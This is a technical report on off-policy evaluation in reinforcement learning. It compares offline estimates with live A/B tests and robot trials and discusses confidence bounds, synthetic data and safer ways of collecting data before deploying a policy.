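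*Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) compared offline estimates with the results of 39 of the advertising company Criteo's A/B tests, which covered a few hundred billion recommendations. Each episode was one display of products, and the reward depended on clicks.

The policies were not close, even though each episode had only one step, because each action is a whole ranked list. There are about 860 billion ways to fill six slots from 100 products, so two systems that rank products similarly can give very different probabilities to the exact list that a customer saw. In one test, capping the weights at 100 kept the noise low enough to detect a 1 per cent change, but guaranteeing an equally small bias required a cap above $10^{23}$.

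Capping the weights removes reward where the new system chooses a list much more often than the old one did. If those choices are what make the new system better, the estimate misses much of the improvement. Normalising compensates by assuming that the missing part performs like the rest, but this assumption can fail when customers differ. In Gilotte and colleagues' example, registered customers are a tenth of the total, and each is worth ten times as much as any other customer. A new system serves them better and raises the overall average from 1.9 to 2.1. Capping removes 30 per cent of the registered customers' weight and none of the others', so the normalised estimate is 1.8, which is below the old system's average.

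Their solution is to normalise within groups of similar displays, or separately for each display. The table shows how the estimators did with weights capped at 100.

| Estimator | Correlation with the live change | Predicted improvements that were real | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
| Capped, normalised overall | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| Capped, normalised by group | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
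| Capped, normalised for each display | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

All four estimators used the same logs, so the choice of formula determined whether they were useless or fairly useful for screening. Even the best estimator was wrong about nearly half the improvements it predicted. Some of the disagreement must come from the live tests, which are noisy because clicks are rare, so even a perfect offline estimator would not have reached a correlation of 1.

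A newer comparison from Netflix found much closer agreement for a smaller change. In *Beyond Raw Engagement*, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) estimated how much viewing activity Netflix would lose by removing a row of titles from its homepage. The system had recorded its selection probabilities, and the researchers used only rows with at least 100 observations. Across 11 A/B tests that removed rows, the estimates had an $R^2$ of 0.82 with the measured losses, or a correlation of about 0.9 if $R^2$ is the squared correlation.

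Removing one row leaves the rest of the homepage policy unchanged, so this is close to a near-policy evaluation. The gap between 0.49 and 0.9 is consistent with nearer policies being easier to evaluate, but the companies, rewards and estimators also differed. Guo and colleagues chose their estimator after trying several, and there were only 11 tests.

*Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (Zhou, Loh and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that adjusts an existing controller for advertising bids. The engineers deliberately kept its actions small. Once a day, for each campaign, the policy picks one of nine combinations of settings near the usual ones. The researchers treated each day as a separate one-step episode. They trained the policy on 21 days of data and evaluated it on another 7, using logs in which the system had picked among the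 nine combinations uniformly at random. No importance weight can therefore exceed 9, and the effective sample size is at least a ninth of the log, whatever the policy.

The offline estimate was that cost per click would fall by 0.34 per cent and revenue would rise by 0.05 per cent. A seven-day live test then found that cost per click fell by 0.25 per cent and revenue was flat. The offline figures cover only campaigns in their last week, while the live figures cover all campaigns. Among campaigns that ended during the live test, cost per click rose by 0.18 per cent. In the two months after the launch, campaigns in their last week had 0.72 per cent lower costs than a small comparison group, but this difference was not tested for significance. The live test and the offline estimate agreed on the direction of the overall change in cost, but the closeness of the 0.34 and 0.25 per cent figures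 may be partly luck.

### Robots that act inside a learned video

For robots, the learned model is often a video generator that predicts what the cameras will show, given the current images and the robot's next movements. The policy chooses movements based on the predicted images, the model predicts the images that follow, and this repeats until the episode ends. A person or another model then judges whether the video shows success.

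*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compared a simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot. The main comparison used 80 combinations of scene and instruction and 8-second episodes. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low.

The researchers then changed the scenes. For the strongest version of the policy, the model correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would matter least, a new background more and an unfamiliar object most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates across these conditions was 0.86. The versions were harder to compare on unfamiliar objects because they all did badly. The model also sometimes made objects appear from nowhere, and the researchers list generating consistent videos of a minute or more as an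 unsolved problem.

Unfamiliar behaviour tests a log more directly than unfamiliar scenery does. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) built 18 policies of widely varying skill and ran each 20 times on a real robot and 50 times in each learned model. Success rates in a model trained on 30 hours of the robot's own unsupervised play had a correlation of 0.88 with the real ones. Models trained on 6 hours of human-operator data did worse. When a policy behaved in a way that was rare in that data, their predictions tended to drift back to a familiar outcome, most often a false success.

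The amounts of data differed in that comparison, but Yin and colleagues also compared models trained on 6 hours of each kind. These models predicted successful episodes about equally well, but the one trained on robot play was more accurate for missed grasps, slips and collisions. Variety alone isn't enough, however, because data from people playing freely gave the worst policy evaluations. Yin and colleagues suggest that the variety in the data has to resemble the variety in what policies do.

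Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured the bias towards success on a physical arm that picks up and places a cup. When they trained their model further on successful demonstrations alone, its predictions for 27 of 30 failed attempts looked more like success than failure. They then altered the movements in successful demonstrations, ran the altered versions to see which failed, and added the results to the training data. That number fell to 10 for one trained model and 12 for another.

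The type of failure in the log mattered too. In simulation, Xu and colleagues added the same number of failures either from altered demonstrations or from a policy's own fresh attempts. The model's scores for successful and failed actions differed by 0.124 with the altered demonstrations and by 0.014 with the fresh attempts. An altered demonstration shows what happens when a different action follows the same start, which is the comparison an evaluator has to make. But the repaired model also became more pessimistic. In one set of simulated tasks, it wrongly predicted failure for 38 per cent of successful attempts, up from 31 per cent.

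*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the highest correlation, 0.983, for six policies with 90 real sessions each, but its test was easier. For each session, the model received the first image and the actions the policy had produced, in order. The policy did not have to react to the model's predicted images, so a prediction error could not lead it into further wrong actions. The test also requires recorded actions, which a team would not have for a policy that has never run.

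A good correlation can also hide mistakes about how policies fail, because a success rate counts every failure the same, regardless of when it happens or how much harm it does. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared seven learned models with reference runs in simulators and on a robot. All seven were poor at predicting the stage of the task at which each policy tended to fail, including the model that best tracked overall success rates.

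### Policies that never get a live test

Field logs contain problems that a simulator lacks unless a programmer thought to include them. Doctors act on things they don't write down, advertising markets change from day to day, and a successful change may improve results by only a quarter of a per cent. Field results are therefore the best check on whether an estimate is useful in practice, but they come from an unrepresentative set of policies.

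*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that production systems confine a learning system to a narrow part of an existing process. Meta, for example, lets one tune the settings of a bidding controller. Candidate policies usually also have to perform well in offline evaluation. Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of their policy offline and report a live test only for the one they selected. One of the rejected versions had a higher estimated revenue than the selected one, and the other had a lower estimated cost. Without live results for all three, people outside the company cannot check whether the offline estimates ranked them correctly.

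This kind of selection distorts the comparison between estimates and live results. Suppose each estimate is the policy's true improvement plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Across all candidates, the correlation between estimated and true improvement is 0.71. If only the top tenth by estimate get a live test, the correlation among those falls to 0.38, and their estimates are on average twice their true improvements. The live tests would make the estimator look worse at ranking than it is, and the good policies it rejected would remain untested.

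Robot studies have the opposite bias. Yin and colleagues deliberately made policies that ranged from weak to strong, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Their correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.49 at Criteo, doesn't show that robot policies are easier to evaluate than advertising policies. With only 20 real trials, a robot's measured success rate can easily be off by 11 percentage points, which is much larger than the differences an advertising company cares about.

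Gilotte and colleagues could count missed improvements because their 39 policies had all gone live, including those that the offline estimators would have rejected, but engineers had considered all of these policies worth testing. *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes a little further by including a "reversal test" of a policy that the researchers concluded should not be rolled out. Its live experiments had more than 10 million devices in each group. The researchers started each experiment with 0.1 per cent of the traffic per group and then raised it to 5 per cent, which limited the harm a bad policy could do.

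## Deciding whether to deploy

A team can collect a near-policy log only by running a policy close to the one it has not yet evaluated. This is easy for a small update to a running system. If a notification app plans to send slightly fewer messages, last week's log already comes from nearly the same policy. The hospital with the untried dosing program has no such log, and cannot make one without using the program, or something like it, on patients. First deployments and large changes therefore usually have to start from pure offline data, although they carry the most risk.

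### How many episodes a decision needs

Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 1, and the team wants a 95 per cent confidence interval that extends 0.05 on either side of the estimate. The average of $n$ episodes from the target policy has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the team needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}540$$

Reweighting a log multiplies the number of episodes needed by $m^T$. The 9-step example based on Chen and colleagues' exploration rates would need about 4,000 near-policy episodes or about 9 million uniformly random ones. With 152 steps per episode, even the near-policy log would need about 14 billion episodes. These estimates were calculated for this report, not taken from the papers.

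The calculation assumes that the estimate's error follows a bell curve, that an episode's weight is unrelated to how far its return falls from the mean, and that the spread is known. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) warns that an analyst also has to estimate the variance from weighted data, which adds uncertainty that ordinary Student-t intervals ignore. The paper instead uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. A one-sided 95 per cent bound then requires 4.36 standard errors instead of the bell curve's 1.64, so a team would need about seven times as many episodes for the same margin.

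FQE or a learned model may need far fewer episodes than weighting. But their errors can be mostly bias, which no estimate of how many episodes are needed accounts for.

### Checks before trusting an estimate

The effective sample size is the easiest check for a weighted estimate. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* suggests, as a practical default, rejecting any set of estimated visit ratios whose effective sample size is below 1 or 5 per cent of the data. A deployment decision also depends on the absolute number. Five per cent of 100,000 episodes is 5,000, which is plenty for the budget above, but 5 per cent of 2,000 is 100, and the interval would then extend about 0.2 on either side.

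The check also can't detect large weights that are possible but absent from the log. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives an example from a simplified Mountain Car task with 20 steps. In 100,000 episodes, the largest weighted return was about 316, but the calculated upper limit was about 2.5 billion. That limit assumes the most extreme action ratio at every step, which may be impossible, but the log alone is not enough to determine how far above 316 a weighted return could be.

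Coverage is harder to check. Yu and colleagues point out that a finite log can lack state-action pairs the target policy needs, even if the behaviour policy could have produced them. For example, an action with a probability of 0.001 has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in 1,000 visits to a state. In a large problem, the analyst can't count visits to every state and has to decide which states to treat as similar. The second moment of the weights that Li and Jiang learn can help, but it reflects only the differences that the chosen value functions can express. If those functions use only age and blood pressure, the second moment could indicate good coverage even when the log contains no kidney patients.

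Analysts can also compare several estimators. If importance sampling and FQE disagree, as they did in ranking Sun and Tang's sepsis policies, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence because the estimators use the same log. If doctors acted on something the chart omits, all the estimates can be wrong in the same way. A doubly robust estimate that starts from FQE's values is also not an independent check on FQE.

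The analyst can also test an estimator by using it to estimate the behaviour policy's value and comparing the result with the average return in held-out episodes. An estimator that fails has a serious problem. Passing is only weak evidence that it will be accurate for a target policy that differs greatly from the behaviour policy, because the test involves no policy mismatch.

### A lower bound on the policy's value

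For a deployment decision, the most useful number may be a value that the policy very probably exceeds. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh compute one as follows:

1. Rescale all returns to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Multiply each episode's return by its importance weight to get $X_i$. The average of $X_i$ over many logs is the target's value.
3. Choose a cap $c$ and replace every $X_i$ above it with $c$, giving $Y_i = \min(X_i, c)$. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the value.
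4. Subtract a margin for sampling error.

With $n$ episodes and an allowed failure probability of $\delta$, the result is

$$V(\pi) \;\ge\; \bar Y - \frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} - \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma_Y^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\bar Y$ and $\hat\sigma_Y^2$ are the mean and variance of the capped returns. A high cap makes the middle term large, while a low cap removes too much of the average. The analyst must not choose the cap using the same episodes that enter the bound, so the method picks it on a twentieth of the log and computes the bound on the rest.

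In Mountain Car, the average weighted return was 0.191, and the best cap, around 100, gave a 95 per cent lower bound of 0.154. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the largest possible weighted return, gave −5,831,000, and the formula above without a cap gave −129,703. Both bounds are useless because the value cannot be negative. Anderson's inequality, which depends on the largest observed return, gave 0.055, but it applies only if a single behaviour policy produced the whole log. The capped bound allows several behaviour policies, so it suits a pure offline history if the system recorded its action probabilities.

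The bound also remains valid if the target takes actions that the behaviour policy never took. Because the rescaled returns are never negative, leaving out those episodes can only lower the estimate. The bound may not hold if the action probabilities are wrong, if actions were chosen for reasons that the log does not record, or if the world has changed since the log was made. It applies only to the average return, so a policy can pass while harming a small group.

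Thomas and colleagues then applied the method to advertising, using a simulator built from a large company's website data. Each episode had 20 steps, and the reward was the number of clicks. The old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per episode and the new one 0.086. With 2 million episodes from the old policy, the 95 per cent lower bound for the new one was 0.077, just above the old policy's value. They thought this gain might be too small to justify the cost of switching, so they collected another 3 million episodes, which raised the bound to 0.0803. They then deployed the new policy in the simulator and added a million episodes from it to the data. The paper gives the final bound as 0.81, evidently a misprint for 0.081.

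Testing the new policy directly would have taken far less data. If clicks are roughly independent, a trial of about 2,600 episodes has a 50% chance of producing a lower confidence bound above 0.0765, using a normal approximation. The evaluation from logged data needed 2 million episodes because a different policy generated them and because the guarantee doesn't rely on that approximation. A website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day can log that many episodes, but an intensive care unit can't.

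Jiang and Li remark that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic and that practitioners use bell-curve approximations instead. The bootstrap, another approximate method, recomputes the estimate on many random resamples of the log and uses the spread of the results. According to *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), bootstrapping importance-weighted returns needs about a tenth as much data as strict bounds do. However, resampling can't produce a rare episode that the log lacks, so the interval may be too narrow when the weights are most likely to mislead.

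An evaluation can use value functions instead of weights. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) finds all the $Q$ functions in a chosen family that are compatible with the log, and reports the lowest and highest policy values they give. If the true $Q$ is outside the family, the interval may not contain the policy's true value.

A team comparing many candidates needs a stricter bound for each. To limit the total risk of error across 20 candidates to 5 per cent, the team can allow each bound only a 0.25 per cent chance of failing, which makes the square-root term in the formula above about 35 per cent larger. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) chooses the candidate with the highest lower bound instead of the highest estimate, which counts against policies with little supporting evidence.

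### Adding synthetic episodes

If the log contains little relevant data, an analyst can train a generative model on it and simulate more. Treating the simulated episodes as real is dangerous, because thousands of them can make a confidence interval very narrow without making the model more accurate. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to use simulated episodes and still get valid intervals.

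Their method for a policy's overall value, called DR-PPI, splits the log in half. It fits a generative model to one half and simulates $N$ episodes under the target policy. It then uses the $n/2$ real episodes in the other half, $D_2$, to correct the simulated average:

$$\hat V_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde G_i + \frac{2}{n}\sum_{j \in D_2}\left(\rho_j G_j - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\tilde G_{j,k}\right)$$

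Here $\rho_j G_j$ is the weighted return of a real episode, $\tilde G_i$ is the return of a simulated one, and the $\tilde G_{j,k}$ are the returns of $M$ simulated episodes that start from the same state as episode $j$. If the model overestimates returns, both simulated averages are too high by about the same amount, so the error cancels. The method repeats this with the halves swapped, averages the two results, and builds a normal-approximation interval around the average.

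The correction still contains the full importance weights, so simulation can't remove the noise they cause. The table shows the lengths of the 95 per cent intervals in four tests. MIMIC-IV is a hospital database. Its behaviour data come from patients given low potassium doses, and its target data come from patients given higher ones.

| Method | Inventory control | Simulated sepsis | HalfCheetah | MIMIC-IV |
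|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, bell curve | 1,930 | 1.58 | 282 | 1.19 |
| Importance sampling, bootstrap | 1,982 | 1.48 | 272 | 1.09 |
| Synthetic episodes treated as real, bell curve | 55 (missed) | 0.008 (missed) | 152 (missed) | 0.008 (missed) |
| DR-PPI | 1,918 | 1.19 | 282 | 1.19 |

Treating simulated episodes as real gave by far the shortest intervals, but all four missed the true value. DR-PPI's intervals contained it in 96 to 98 per cent of repeated runs, but they were appreciably shorter only in the sepsis simulation. The true value there was −0.56, so an interval of length 1.19 centred on it would still include zero. Mandyam and colleagues report that DR-PPI helps most when outcomes are random and the generative model is good.

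Mandyam and colleagues recommend using whichever interval is narrower, DR-PPI's or the bootstrap's. The narrower of two 95 per cent intervals can miss the true value more than 5 per cent of the time, so this approach needs care. They leave a rigorous rule for choosing between the intervals to future work.

Their other method, CP-Gen, estimates the value from one particular starting state, such as a given stage of a disease. It pairs real episodes with simulated ones that start in the same state and follow the same behaviour policy, and records the differences in return. It reweights these differences towards the target policy and adds the range of their middle 95 per cent to the model's estimate to form an interval. Since few episodes share the same start, it pools similar ones. For HalfCheetah, the interval had length 40, compared with 190 for an earlier method that used no simulated data.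 In repeated runs, CP-Gen's intervals contained the true value 92 to 98 per cent of the time.

Both methods depend on the behaviour policy's probabilities. The inventory test had 11 equally likely actions, each with a probability of about 0.091. When Mandyam and colleagues raised five of these probabilities by 0.01 and lowered five others by the same amount, the share of intervals containing the true value fell from 96 to 90 per cent for DR-PPI and from 98 to 84 per cent for CP-Gen. Hospital logs don't contain these probabilities, and estimates of them could easily be that far off. Mandyam and colleagues also cap large weights, which introduces bias that their guarantees don't account for.

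### Choosing an estimator's settings

An analyst who uses FQE has to choose a network size, a learning rate and a training time. The analyst can't pick the settings with the lowest error on held-out data, as in ordinary prediction, because the log never contains the true $Q$. The squared temporal-difference error is a biased substitute, for the same reason that DBRM, which minimises it, is biased. In the earlier coin-toss game it would favour the wrong values, however large the validation set.

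Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran an early large study of a related problem, choosing among trained policies. For each task they trained 256 policies with three learning algorithms and various settings, then ranked them using only the log. Ranking by temporal-difference error worked poorly. The values the algorithms learned during training were too high on every task, and in some humanoid tasks they made the worst group of policies look best. Ranking by values re-estimated with FQE and averaged over starting states worked best.

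Closeness to the log mattered here too. FQE's rank correlation was above 0.9 on most tasks for the two algorithms that keep a policy near the logged actions, but much lower on the humanoid tasks for the third, which has no such constraint. Paine and colleagues used the same FQE settings throughout and left open how to choose them.

More recent methods compare candidate $Q$ functions with one another. LSTD-Tournament, which Pai Liu and colleagues published in 2025, multiplies each candidate's temporal-difference errors by the values of every other candidate and averages the products. Like AGMM, it doesn't square the errors, so the randomness in the next state averages out. It picks the candidate whose largest average, in absolute value, is smallest.

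*Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* multiplies by the difference between two candidates instead. In outline, it chooses the candidate $i$ with the smallest

$$\max_j \left\{ \left| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(s,a,r,s')} \big(Q_i - Q_j\big)(s,a)\,\big[\,Q_i(s,a) - r - \gamma\, Q_i(s',\pi)\,\big] \right| - \text{penalty}_{ij} \right\}$$

where $Q_i(s',\pi)$ is the average over the target's actions. If candidate $j$ happens to be the true $Q$, then $Q_i - Q_j$ is exactly the error in candidate $i$, so the comparison looks for mistakes where candidate $i$ actually makes them. The penalty stops a very bad candidate $j$ from ruining the score of a good candidate $i$. A weighted version also multiplies each term by an estimated visit ratio.

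The table shows the average error in the policy's value after selection. The Hopper figures are in units of return, and those for the four D4RL robots are percentages of the range of policy values.

| Selection rule | Hopper, main tests | Hopper, poor coverage | Four D4RL robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared temporal-difference error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 73% |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalised | 3.09 | 8.04 | 60% |
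| LSTD-Tournament, unnormalised | 2.46 | 6.50 | 59% |
| Pairwise differences | 1.78 | 5.26 | 60% |
| Pairwise differences, weighted | 2.31 | 5.25 | 60% |

On Hopper, replacing squared temporal-difference error with pairwise differences cut the error by more than half. On the D4RL logs, all the tournaments also beat squared temporal-difference error, but the large errors described earlier remained. A selection rule can't do better than the best estimate available, and the paper's D4RL results suggest that a better rule alone would not make FQE reliable.

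The selection methods also work best with near-policy data. The guarantee for the unweighted version requires a condition that always holds if the log comes from the target policy but can fail under distribution shift. Keeping the shift within the strict $1/\gamma^2$ limit that also protects FQE is one way to ensure this condition. The weighted version doesn't need the condition, but it does need good visit ratios. It had the lowest average error in tests where about a tenth of the logged episodes followed the target policy, a share rarely found in a pure offline log.

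### Collecting nearer data

A limited trial is the most direct remedy. In the earlier example, 1,540 episodes from the target policy give the same precision as 9 million random ones. If a team can run such a trial, it needs the old log mainly to decide which policy to test. However, the policy's mistakes during the trial affect real people. If the new policy causes a serious failure in 2 per cent of episodes instead of 1 per cent, the trial causes about 15 extra failures. A smaller trial does less harm but can miss rare problems. Even 300 episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 1 per cent.

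With many candidates, the team also has to divide the trial between them. *Active Offline Policy Selection* (2021) starts from the off-policy estimates and chooses which policy to run next using Bayesian optimisation, which keeps a running estimate of each policy's value and its uncertainty. Because the method treats similar policies as having similar values, a trial of one also improves the estimates for others like it. The paper reports better choices than off-policy estimates alone after a few live interactions. But the method may try a policy because its value is uncertain, and that policy can turn out to be bad. In a recommender system, the team can limit the damage by giving each trial a small share of the traffic. A hospital would first have to exclude any candidate that its doctors consider unsafe.

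Changing the policy gradually can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose the team in the 9-step example starts with a uniformly random policy and wants one that explores with probability 0.1. It could lower the exploration probability to 0.6, then 0.3, then 0.1, evaluating each policy with the log of the previous one. At the same precision, the three evaluations need about 19,000, 6,000 and 4,000 episodes, or 29,000 in total instead of 9 million. However, the team has to deploy two intermediate policies, which takes time and may reduce performance somewhat.

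*High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, turns this into a procedure. The user sets a minimum performance and a failure probability $\delta$, and the algorithm returns a new policy whose probability of being below the minimum is at most $\delta$. It can then repeat the process with new data, but the risk adds up over the rounds. The original paper limited the chance of ever accepting a bad policy to $2\delta$, which Thomas (2017) corrected to $k\delta$ for $k$ rounds in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. Ten rounds at 5 per cent each therefore guarantee only that the total risk is at most 50 per cent. Keeping the total to 5 per cent would require 0.5 per cent in each round, which takes more data.

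Mixing an old policy with a new one can be unsafe even when each works alone. If one policy steers a car left around an obstacle and the other steers it right, a car that chooses between them again at every step may hit the obstacle. The team can avoid this by randomly choosing one policy for each episode, which also lets it limit the new policy to a small share of episodes. In those episodes, however, the new policy chooses every action.

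A team that can already run the target policy safely may get a more accurate estimate of its value by collecting data with a specially designed behaviour policy. *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search* (Hanna, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) shows that the target is not generally the best policy for collecting data about itself. Suppose the target earns a return of 10 in a tenth of episodes and 1 in the rest, so its value is 1.9. A behaviour policy that produced the larger return about 53 per cent of the time would give an importance-weighted return of 1.9 in every episode. Such a policy always exists in a deterministic environment with positive returns, but calculating it requires the value the team is trying to estimate.

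Hanna and colleagues start with the target policy and adjust it after each batch of episodes, making actions more likely if they led to a large squared weighted return. Squaring removes the sign, so large losses can raise an action's probability as readily as large gains. If a crash subtracts 100 points from the return, the adjusted policy may crash more often while collecting data, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road.

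Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust On-Policy Sampling for Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, stay closer to the target policy. In their example, the target policy chooses equally between an action that returns 2 and one that returns 4, so its value is 3. After three episodes, the log contains the first action twice and the second once. Running the target policy once more would give an expected average of 2.75, while deliberately taking the second action would give exactly 3. Their method nudges the policy at every step towards actions under-represented in the log. It can also start from an existing log, but correcting an unbalanced one takes many episodes. If 900 of 1,000 logged choices were the first action, the team would need 800 more of the second to balance them.

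Zhong and colleagues' method avoids importance weights, but each new choice depends on earlier episodes, so standard confidence intervals, which assume independent episodes, no longer strictly apply. *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation* (2026) is a recent example of continuing work on designing data-collection policies. Both designs described here begin at or near the target policy, so they carry much the same risk as running it. The hospital could use them to shorten a trial of its dosing program, but only after deciding from its old charts that the program is safe enough to try.
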